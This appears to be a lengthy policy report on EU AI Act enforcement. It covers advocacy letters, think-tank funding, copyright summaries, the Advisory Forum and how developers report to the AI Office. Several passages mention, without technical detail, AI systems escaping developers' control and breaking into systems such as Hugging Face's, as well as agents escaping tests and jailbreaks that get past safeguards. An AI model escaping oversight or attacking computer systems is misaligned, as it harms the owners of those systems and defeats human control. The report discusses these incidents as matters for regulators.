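Pour Demain's EU policy lead worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of Parliament's internal market committee, according to the OECD's profile *Jimmy Farrell*, so he knows how the text came about and whom to ask about it. SaferAI's head of policy is a former OECD researcher, according to the profile *Chloé Touzet*. One of SaferAI's advisers, Cornelia Kutterer, used to run Microsoft's EU government affairs. Others have gone into government. Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, co-founded GovAI before she worked at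 OpenAI.

Farrell and his colleague David Marti also sit on OECD expert groups. Farrell's group covers AI incidents and Marti's covers risk and accountability, according to the profile *David Marti*.

The EU's Scientific Panel gives the field its most direct formal influence. Three members come from the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (the panel's chair), José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi. Two more, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to work there, according to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. These five make up a twelfth of the panel. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society.

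Panel members serve as independent experts, and the Commission would have struggled to find people who understood frontier risks but had never worked for any of these groups. But a few institutions have trained many of the people who now advise the AI Office, so their shared assumptions could go unchallenged.

### The July letter

Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations, including SaferAI, wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen. Soares reported that the group asked both to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve".

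The signatories thought developers would take the rules seriously only if the Commission was willing to impose penalties when warranted. Chloé Touzet expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She wanted the request on record before the AI Office made its first decisions, so that it would not look like criticism after the event.

An early fine was politically difficult. The EU had just announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and Trump had accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A public letter could not remove that threat, but it let the commissioners cite European support for enforcement.

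The Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks, but by early December it had not announced any model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines under the GPAI rules.

The letter probably did not cause the August requests, since the Office was already planning its first steps in July. Touzet's six months end in early February 2027, and if developers have received only questions by then, they may conclude that fines are unlikely. Axel Voss, an ally of von der Leyen, had already said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk.

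### The November letter

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the heads of state and government in the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

They argued that the risks had changed in kind during 2026. The newest models, with Anthropic's Mythos in front, had acquired dangerous abilities to attack computer systems, and capable AI systems had attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them. Uuk summarises three demands:

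- The EU should enforce the AI Act and the Code of Practice in full. After its requests for information, the Commission should be ready to evaluate models, fine their developers and remove models from the market.
- The EU should build the capacity to check developers' claims, for instance about computing power and test results. The strictest duties currently rest on what developers declare about themselves.
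- The EU should support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board.

The second demand would make the most difference, because fines based on a developer's own account can cover only what the developer admits or others discover. It would also cost the most, because it requires people who can run difficult tests and read a company's technical records.

The signatories were addressing EU leaders who were reluctant to focus on AI. When the leaders arrived in Dublin for their first discussion of AI, Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said there were far more important issues. According to Mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն միշտ էլ ելք է գտել դժվարին իրավիճակներից* (2026), he meant who should represent the EU in peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. The article also describes paralysis and defeatism about AI in European capitals.

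Before the Dublin meeting, Finland and Estonia called for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. In October, Hungary had proposed a team of security-cleared outside evaluators and a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

On 1 December ministers from several countries called for stronger international cooperation on AI safety, and Hungary's technology minister said the EU should initiate a global agreement. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* links their statements to new warnings from Anthropic but does not mention the letter. None of the letter's three demands has been met, but only a few weeks have passed.

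On 18 November, 59 founders and scientists, including Yann LeCun and the chief executives of DeepL and ElevenLabs, also wrote to the same leaders, asking for a large AI budget for 2028–2034 and binding cuts to red tape, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

Governments could satisfy both groups. Most of the founders' complaints about red tape concern company law, stock options and fragmented capital markets rather than frontier safety, and the safety groups say their measures would help European companies. But money for testers and start-ups would come from the same stretched public budgets, and the founders can promise growth in return.

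Open letters may also be losing their effect. The Centre for Future Generations' *Strength in small numbers* argues that public pressure works less well now that Brussels is more polarised and warier of new rules, and that funders increasingly ask what advocacy achieves. The centre has an interest in this conclusion because it specialises in quiet advice to officials, but the two letters offer little evidence against it.

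### Who pays for this work

Blum (2026), in *Think tanks in Brussels*, examined the finances of the larger institutes there for the French government's planning office. He scored 20 of them from 0 to 1 on how varied their funding was. The score is the average of two scales, one for the number of funders and the other for the number of types, such as companies, foundations and governments. His results fit this formula:

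score = ½ × [(*n* − 1)/59 + (*k* − 1)/4]

Here *n* is the number of funders and *k* is the number of funder types. Bruegel, an economics think tank with 60 funders of five types, scores 1. CEPS, with 42 funders of four types and a budget of €6.2 million a year, scores 0.722. The Centre for Future Generations has three funders of one type, so it scores ½ × 2/59, or 0.017. Most of its money has come from two Dutch foundations.

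The formula penalises groups that turn down corporate money. An institute funded by 60 foundations and no one else would score only 0.5. The Centre for Future Generations refuses money from political parties and does not let governments or companies become its main funders, so its low score partly reflects a rule meant to protect its independence.

Reliance on a few donors is still risky. In 2025 the centre spent €7.28 million but took in €5.58 million, and covered the difference from reserves. It says it planned the deficit and is now looking for more funders. If it doesn't find them, it will have to shrink.

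Other groups depend on large donors too. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. GovAI has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. In an application on Manifund, CeSIA listed failing to attract enough money and skilled people among the main risks to its plans.

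Of the organisations whose funding is known in any detail, SaferAI is the least open about its funders. In its appeal on Manifund, it said it could not publish a full list of them and described them only as institutions and individuals from the wider AI safety field. This lack of disclosure was a modest concern for a young research group, but it matters more now that SaferAI works for the AI Office as FAR.AI's partner in the CBRN contract.

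The same appeal shows how small the field is. Gleave decided to give SaferAI most of the roughly $125,000 he had left to distribute, and said he had no significant relationship with its team. His organisation and SaferAI are now partners, and he sits on the Scientific Panel. None of this suggests wrongdoing, but a regulator that wants independent opinions should notice when its advisers and contractors have funded one another.

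#### Does the money decide the conclusions?

Blum does not think funders usually dictate results. Researchers often choose a topic first and then look for a foundation to pay for it. Funding does influence the field, because subjects that attract grants get studied more. He notes that experts generally prefer money that comes from several sources, lasts for several years or is not tied to a project. By that standard, a foundation that gives general support may leave researchers freer than a public body that pays for one project at a time. CEPS relies heavily on EU institutions for funding, often for specific projects, so it depends partly on the Commission, whose work it assesses.

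Corporate money is the main alternative, and the funders' interests are more obvious. Blum estimates that Google gives about €1 million a year to the institutes in his sample, more than any other company. According to The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels’ most influential think tanks* (2025), journalists at Follow the Money traced at least €115 million of about €350 million in think-tank funding to American sources. Much of that €115 million went to American institutes with an interest in Brussels, such as Carnegie. In his narrower sample, Blum found about €4 million a year in American funding.

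Industry still has far more to spend. The Centre for Future Generations compares the €151 million a year that the digital industry spends on lobbying the EU with the roughly €4 million paid out in 2025 by the European AI & Society Fund, which the centre calls the field's largest dedicated funder in Europe. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole industry against one fund. The centre itself spent almost twice as much as the fund that year, though not all of it on AI. Even so, the fund's grants and the centre's entire budget total about €11 million, less than the industry spends on lobbying the EU in a month.

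### Present and future harms

Digital-rights groups worry that this money and expertise draw regulators' attention towards spectacular dangers and away from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that people already suffer. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology wants the AI Office to cover the full range of risks. In November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, through which companies and civil society advise the Commission, elected her as one of two co-chairs, so she can now argue for this from an official position.

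Discrimination was removed from the Code of Practice's compulsory list of risks after Google and Microsoft asked for the change. There is no sign that the safety groups asked for it, so the removal supports the critics less than it seems to.

Some Europeans suspect that developers talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. Semafor's *Europe should build AI* replies that many senior people in AI were worried long before they had anything to sell. That is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, although sincere people can also be wrong. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, called a former Anthropic researcher's warning in September "ridiculous", according to Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți*. European officials replied that the AI Act already dealt with such risks.

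The citizens' movement Eumans takes the warnings seriously but sees the danger in concentrated power. In *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026), it objects that a handful of companies and two governments set nearly all the terms on which AI develops. On this view, a model that stays under its developer's control could still do great harm, because the developer would have too much power.

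Touzet's argument that regulators should not wait for a visible disaster is one reply to the critics. The November signatories could add that the first warnings had already come. Hugging Face's systems were broken into, so loss of control is no longer purely a future harm. Mass casualties from an AI-designed weapon remain a forecast, and the break-in provides little evidence of how likely they are.

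The critics have a stronger case about staff. The AI Office's AI Safety unit is small, and a tester who spends a month on loss of control cannot spend that month on discrimination. There is much less evidence that donations for frontier safety would otherwise go to digital-rights groups. Some of the safety groups' demands would help both sides, since an office able to check developers' test results could check for bias as well as hacking ability.

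Lena-Maria Böswald of interface has suggested reducing the competition for staff by having the AI Office and the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. Work on a chatbot's effect on minors or elections could then inform supervision of the model behind it.

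## What do digital-rights, consumer and creators' groups want?

These groups want the AI Office to take discrimination, privacy and copyright as seriously as cyberattacks and loss of control. They also want developers to publish more about how they build their models. They have softened some cuts to the rules but have obtained little new information from developers. Since June 2026, some of them have had seats on the Advisory Forum, whose advice does not bind the Commission.

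### Digital-rights groups

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of organisations that campaign on privacy, surveillance and free expression. Its members include Access Now and Amnesty International, and it works with AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making. Much of these groups' work on AI concerns how police forces, employers and public authorities use it, so many of their demands affect developers of general-purpose models only indirectly.

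The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT) has addressed the models more directly. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) noted that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, and that the preamble mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. CDT wanted these on the list of risks that developers must always assess, but the final Code left them off.

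According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters thought that companies building products on a model should be responsible for such harm, because the model's developer cannot know every use. In *Human rights are universal, not optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Harris and Caroli called the draft's logic faulty. The drafters' reasoning works for a recruitment tool that an employer has set up badly, but less well if the model itself favours male candidates. Every product built on that model may inherit the bias, and only the developer can examine all the training data.

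Brando Benifei said the final Code included important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. But he and other members of Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

EDRi's main campaign this year was against the AI Omnibus. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi and eight other organisations urged Parliament to reject the law. Parliament passed it, but without the Commission's proposal to end public registration for products that are used in a high-risk area, such as hiring, but that their providers do not consider high-risk. This was one of the changes the groups had fought hardest. Providers must still register these products, but they no longer have to state publicly where they sell them or why they consider them exempt.

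Lawmakers also kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organisations must carry out before they use a high-risk system. EDRi fears that these organisations will simply reuse their data-protection paperwork. Much will depend on the official template, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk.

The Omnibus lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their models. They may do so only where necessary, and must keep the data secure and delete it afterwards. EDRi worries that using such data will become a normal part of AI development. Its position is awkward because digital-rights groups also want developers to look for discrimination, and a developer may need data on ethnicity to find it.

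### Consumers and workers

BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, wants a strong regulator for AI products that people use. Its *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) criticised much of the proposal but welcomed more powers for the AI Office, which the final law granted.

Consumer groups can also use the AI Office's complaint tool to report a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The Commission assesses each complainant's standing, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. It is unclear how readily the Commission will accept complaints from a group that acts for consumers in general.

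Trade unions have two worries about AI. Journalists, actors and musicians see models as competitors that developers have trained on their work, and their unions have joined the creators' campaign described below. Many other workers are mainly concerned about how employers use AI. EDRi objected when the Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and into machinery law. It argued that machinery law deals with product safety and is not designed to cover AI that monitors workers, assigns their tasks or sets their pace.

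### The dispute over training data

According to the Act's preamble, the training summaries that GPAI developers must publish should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. The Commission published the template for these summaries on 24 July 2025. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), from Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC), quotes Henna Virkkunen calling the template "an easy-to-use document".

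The template is six pages long and has three parts. The first asks for general information about the developer, the model and the types of training data, such as text or images. The second covers the sources:

- public datasets;
- private datasets;
- material scraped from websites;
- data from users;
- synthetic data;
- any other sources.

The third part asks how the developer respected opt-outs from text and data mining and removed illegal content.

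Developers must name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies need only name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large developer that scraped a million domains would therefore name 100,000 of them.

#### Why creators call it too thin

Six days after the template came out, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected both it and the Code of Practice. Their *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, the recording industry's federation, said the template would not give "sufficient" transparency about most of the copyright works used for training. They asked the Commission to revise the template and to enforce Article 53 "in a meaningful way".

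Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer has trained a model on her book. If the book was in a well-known public dataset, she might find the dataset named in the summary and search it for her title. If the developer bought the book as part of a private collection, or scraped it from a small website outside the top 10%, the summary would probably not help her. Even if it listed the website, she would not learn which pages the developer had copied.

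In December 2024, before the Commission settled the template, a task force of the French government's advisory council on copyright concluded that naming the main data sources was not enough and that the Act did not rule out a list of the protected works used (CSPLA, 2024). The Commission chose a less detailed summary.

#### Trade secrets

Developers reply that their choice of training data is a trade secret, because rivals could copy a successful mix. The Act partly supports them, since its preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and that takes due account of trade secrets.

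This argument is strongest for the proportions of different kinds of data, the filtering methods and the private collections a developer has paid for. It is weaker for a list of book titles, which would reveal little about how the developer used the books. Developers have another reason to avoid such a list, since it would help authors sue them.

A complete list of copyrighted works scraped from the web would be impractical, because a developer may scrape billions of pages and copyright covers most of them. Books, films and recordings are easier to identify. A search tool that let authors look up their own works would reveal less to rivals than a published list, but the template does not require such a tool.

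#### Have developers published the summaries?

Hardly any developers published the required summaries of their training content at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many of these companies had released updated models since the duty began.

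Blankvoort and Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Gahntz of Mozilla developed 242 measures for judging a summary, including whether it is clear, complete and easy to find. Missing summaries were one of the two subjects of the AI Office's first information requests, in August, although the three researchers had worried that it would put other duties first. Creators have therefore got some enforcement of the template, which they consider inadequate, but the template itself has not improved.

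They may have more success through changes to copyright law. In May 2026 the Commission opened a consultation for its review of the Copyright Directive, which covers AI and the impersonation of performers (Buza and Giardini, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). Parliament's legal affairs committee has also produced a *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), but such a report cannot change the law.

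For now, authors cannot formally complain to the AI Office about a missing summary, because the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is not open to them. If the developer has signed the Code's copyright chapter, they can write to its contact for copyright complaints. They can also go to court.

### The Advisory Forum

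The Advisory Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on how to apply the AI Act. Article 67 establishes the forum and requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among businesses, between small companies and others. The Commission appoints members for two years and can reappoint them once. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) have permanent seats.

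#### A late start

Applications to join the Forum closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026. In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals complained to the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, about the delay and the lack of information. They included BEUC, EDRi, CDT Europe and the public service union EPSU. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, they argued that without the Forum, the AI Office discussed the rules mainly with national governments. Groups without contacts in Brussels found it hard to take part.

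The letter may have speeded up the appointments, but they came too late for the Forum to advise on the AI Omnibus, because Parliament and the Council had already reached their deal on 7 May.

#### Who has seats

The Commission chose 174 members for the AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applications. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), counts 36 members who represent registered non-profits, or about 21%. ECNL, which has a seat itself, considers this too few. However, academics also count as non-commercial, so the Forum's total non-commercial share is higher than 21%.

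OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have seats on the EU's advisory body for the AI Act, as do trade associations such as DigitalEurope, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*. Campaign groups can therefore question developers in an official setting. They cannot do this in the Code of Practice signatories' taskforce, which has already met four times.

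On 16 November, at its second meeting, the Forum elected two co-chairs to two-year terms, neither of whom works for a frontier developer. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe represents the Forum's non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes represents its commercial members. Santos Nunes is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered predictive analytics.

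The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the AI Office presented topics on which it might seek the forum's advice, and that members split into groups to discuss AI agents or AI companions. Companions matter most to consumer and children's groups, because users can become emotionally dependent on them. Agents interest a wider range of members, because an agent can make unwanted purchases for a consumer or break into computer systems.

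#### What its advice can do

The Forum's advice is not binding. It cannot demand information from a developer, and it has no equivalent of the Scientific Panel's qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 67* page says only that the Forum may prepare opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission", so it may not be able to issue one on its own initiative. The Forum must publish an annual report, which could show whether the Commission had asked for its views.

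The Advisory Forum has a firmer role in standards, because the Commission must consult it, among others, when preparing a request for a harmonised standard, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). This would include any request for a standard to replace the Code of Practice. Digital-rights groups could use that consultation to argue again for compulsory assessment of discrimination, though the Commission could still refuse.

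### Common ground with groups focused on catastrophic risk

Safety groups and creators' groups both want the Commission to use its powers. Safety groups such as SaferAI asked for firm enforcement in their letters of July and November 2026. Creators had asked a year earlier for firm enforcement of the training-data summary requirement.

The safety groups and EDRi also agree that outsiders should be able to check what developers say. The safety groups tend to stress verification by officials, while EDRi puts more weight on public registers, which journalists and the people affected can also read.

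Incident reporting is useful to both. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to property. A developer might therefore have to report a chatbot that leaked people's medical records, as well as an agent that escaped from a test.

They disagree more about priorities, as Daniel Leufer's remark about "so-called existential risks" showed. In Uuk's summary, the November letter refers to systemic risk, cyberattacks and loss of control, not extinction. The dispute is mainly over which risks developers must assess and which the AI Office's few specialists should work on first, rather than over terminology.

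Digital-rights groups are also less willing than safety groups to let developers define the problem in their own safety frameworks. In a joint letter on the draft Code, published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that if assessing a risk is optional, a developer that has not selected it can argue that it need not share information about that risk with European companies that build on its model. Safety groups also distrust developers' claims, but the risks they care about most are already on the compulsory list.

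Digital-rights groups are sometimes more lenient towards developers, as with the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. The ban can apply to a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. EDRi supports action against this abuse but argues that a company should not be liable just because someone can "jailbreak" its system (get around the safeguards). It fears that developers would otherwise block sexual health information and lawful adult content. Safety testers, however, treat a successful jailbreak as a serious weakness in itself if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

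## How do developers deal with the AI Office from day to day?

A frontier developer sends the AI Office a fixed set of documents, mostly around the time it releases a new model, and answers the Office's questions in informal talks. Developers that sign the Code of Practice can expect more trust and fewer demands. But since August 2026, the Office's visible actions have depended more on whether a company cooperated and what its models did than on whether it had signed.

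### From training plan to release

Suppose an American company is planning its first model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It may not have settled the size of the model, but it has booked its chips, so it can estimate the training compute from the hardware. The Commission's guidelines accept this method too:

*C* ≈ *N* × *t* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *t* the training time in seconds, *H* the maximum number of operations one chip can do per second, and *U* the share of that maximum the chips reach in practice. With 20,000 chips each running for 90 days at 40% of a maximum of 10^15 operations per second, the estimate is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the threshold.

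The company settles this plan on 1 March 2027, before any training, so it has two weeks from that day to notify the Commission. Developers must file such documents through EU SEND, a secure online platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page also lists an e-mail address for notifications.

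| Document | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of the model | Two weeks after the company knows the model will cross the threshold | 15 March 2027 |
| Safety and Security Framework | Finished within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release; sent within five business days | Finished by 12 April, sent by 19 April |
| Model report | By the day of release | 1 September 2027, if the model comes out that day |
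| Updated model report | Normally every six months for a company's most capable models | 1 March 2028 |

The Act sets the notification deadline. The other deadlines come from the Code, so they bind only signatories. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith send its full model report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends a shorter interim report at once. The company does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

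A developer that has not signed the Code uses EU SEND to explain how it intends to comply with the Act by other means.

### The authorised representative

Before the release, the American company must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. The representative can be the company's European subsidiary or an outside firm, such as the one Mätzler founded. Developers of open-source models need a representative only if the model poses systemic risk.

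Under Article 54 of the Act, the representative has to:

- check that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to verify compliance, if it makes a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the Office in any action it takes over the model.

The AI Office can deal with the representative, the developer, or both. If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the Office why. A subsidiary is unlikely to do this to its parent company. An outside firm is freer to do so, but it would lose a client.

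### When something goes wrong

Developers also report serious incidents through EU SEND, on a template from the Commission. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets exact limits for the first one:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
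- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would fall under the five-day limit if the rules cover it at all. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before it told the public. Benifei may not have known this, because developers' reports to the Office are confidential.

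The time limits start on the day the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time than one that notices an incident immediately.

### Answering questions

The AI Office asks developers most of its questions informally. When it sends a formal request, it sets the deadline in the request. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* gives 14 days as the general rule for sharing documentation, but in the Code that limit applies to requests from companies that build on the model, not to requests from the Office.

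WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises developers to decide in advance who is responsible for a reply to the Office, who checks its accuracy and when lawyers review it. It also advises them to keep their documents consistent. The Office can compare a model report with later incident reports and ask about any contradictions.

### What signing the Code changes

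To sign, a company e-mails the AI Office a form with the signature of a senior executive. There is no deadline. The current signatories include:

- the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- the Canadian company Cohere;
- the European companies Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI.

The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February, while the European Commission now lists 21 plus xAI. The August 2025 list included several very small firms that are no longer listed, so the drop matters little for frontier models. No major Chinese developer has signed.

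xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far.

Meta confirmed on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, though the AI Act still applies to it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe.

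The European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and to trust them more because they are open about their methods. Developers who haven't signed should explain how their own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. The Commission warns that these developers may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

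#### Has the Commission treated outsiders differently?

Nothing made public since August shows that it has. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and both received the August requests, as did several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In November the Office sent further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, because of the incidents with their models. It has not announced any step under the AI Act against Meta or xAI.

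The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues, whether or not they had signed the Code. Signing would have been a poor criterion, since *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI and Google, both signatories, had not published the required summary, and neither had xAI. Microsoft, another signatory, had published one for its Phi model, but it was the only one of the five summaries reviewed that failed the assessment.

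The Commission has not published a full list of recipients or the questions it asked each company, so companies that did not sign the Code may have received longer letters than those that did. Signing may also help a company only when the Commission sets a fine, because the Commission must then take the company's commitments under the Code into account. Until then, Meta has little visible reason to regret not signing.

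### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office announced the Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to help signatories apply the Code in the same way. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that most signatories joined at the start. Members can comment on the Office's guidance and must meet at least once a year. They had met four times by mid-July.

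A public document called the Vademecum contains the rules of procedure and lists the members. The rules include safeguards under competition law, which forbids rivals from exchanging sensitive information such as future prices or unannounced launch dates.

Forecasting, one subject of the early meetings, shows why the Taskforce needs these safeguards. In its framework, each signatory divides systemic risks into tiers of danger and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. This estimate reveals a good deal about the company's next launch. Members can safely compare forecasting methods, but they should give the forecasts themselves only to the AI Office.

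The Taskforce has also discussed how to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works and how to assess harmful manipulation. The discussion of manipulation partly continues a dispute from the drafting of the Code, when companies argued that manipulation was hard to measure in a model alone.

#### The July meeting

At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office explained how developers can study the way people use a model after its release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that these studies should supplement the tests developers run before release. For instance, a test can show that a model is able to write malware, but developers need records of its use to learn how often people ask for it.

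The members then turned to "marginal-risk" clauses, which some developers include in their frameworks to let them relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little risk when people can already use another.

This may be true of a single release, but if every developer has such a clause, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The AI Office told the signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the Office wants strict evidence and procedures before a developer relies on one.

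On copyright, the Office went through what signatories must publish about their web crawlers, including how those crawlers follow robots.txt. Rights holders should get an automatic notice when that information changes.

The Taskforce cannot amend the Code, so Digital Magazin overstates the results when it presents them as new obligations. But a company takes a risk if it ignores the AI Office's reading of a clause, because the Office also enforces the rules.

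### Informal help and informal supervision

In the first year of the technical compliance dialogues, the Commission expected companies to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff. Mätzler, who saw this while representing several developers, calls the approach "very cooperative". The Office expected companies to use that year to check whether the rules covered them, prepare their documents and appoint a representative by August 2026.

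The dialogues continue alongside formal action, and the European Commission says they may intensify. In early September, after the first requests had gone out, the Commission's spokesman said the Commission had just spoken to OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity, according to TecnoAndroid.

The Commission also offers general help, which matters more to smaller companies. Under the AI Pact, launched before most of the Act applied, companies voluntarily pledged to plan how they would govern AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk and train their staff. More than 100 companies made pledges in September 2024, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta. The Pact also includes webinars.

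The AI Act Service Desk, which opened in October 2025, answers companies' questions online. Its published answers, based partly on questions from the Pact's webinars, occasionally matter to frontier developers. For example, the Act does not mention AI agents, but the European Commission explains in these answers that the Act's rules for models and systems cover them. It adds that a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can count towards classing it as a systemic risk.

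The AI Office sometimes gives more detailed advice. In October, the European Commission published a legal analysis of the Code's Commitment 8. The analysis includes a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company and compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

### Who gains from close contact?

Developers know their models far better than any official. In an informal talk, an engineer can explain a half-finished test or admit that a safeguard works badly, which a company's lawyers would be unlikely to allow in a formal reply. The AI Office can then ask for a change before the model comes out, without proving that anyone broke the law.

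Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the best comparison, because it has worked this way with large technology companies for years. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) summarises the regulator's own figures. The regulator dealt with about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025, mostly through voluntary talks. In 2024 and 2025 it made recommendations on 59% of launches, with a median of three per product. About 95% of products launched without delay caused by the regulator.

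These figures show that a regulator can ask for many changes without delaying companies, but they don't measure how important the changes were. A regulator that almost never delays a launch may be asking only for minor changes. The Irish authority can also request a pause, as it did with Meta in 2024, and has urgent powers if a company refuses.

The AI Office had no such powers during its first year of dialogues. Bertuzzi reported that large developers hesitated to share information during that year. Many companies also published no training summary. Later, the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic but still lacked a full picture of their incidents.

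Dialogue can also give developers influence over their own supervision. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It needs the companies' technical help, but must make sure they don't end up deciding what it can test.

The Taskforce carries the greater risk, because it discusses what the Code means for every signatory and no campaign group, rights holder or independent scientist has a seat. If all the companies call a strict reading unworkable, only the officials have a professional reason to disagree. The AI Office does publish accounts of the meetings, and its position on marginal-risk clauses in July was stricter than developers would probably have chosen. It could reduce the risk further by asking the Scientific Panel and the Advisory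 Forum to comment on important interpretations before it settles them with the companies.

The Commission has published no comparable record of its dialogues with individual developers. Trade secrets and security justify withholding some information, but it could still publish how many changes it asked for and how many the companies made, as the Irish authority does with its recommendations.

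## How did EU bodies seek access to Anthropic's Mythos model?

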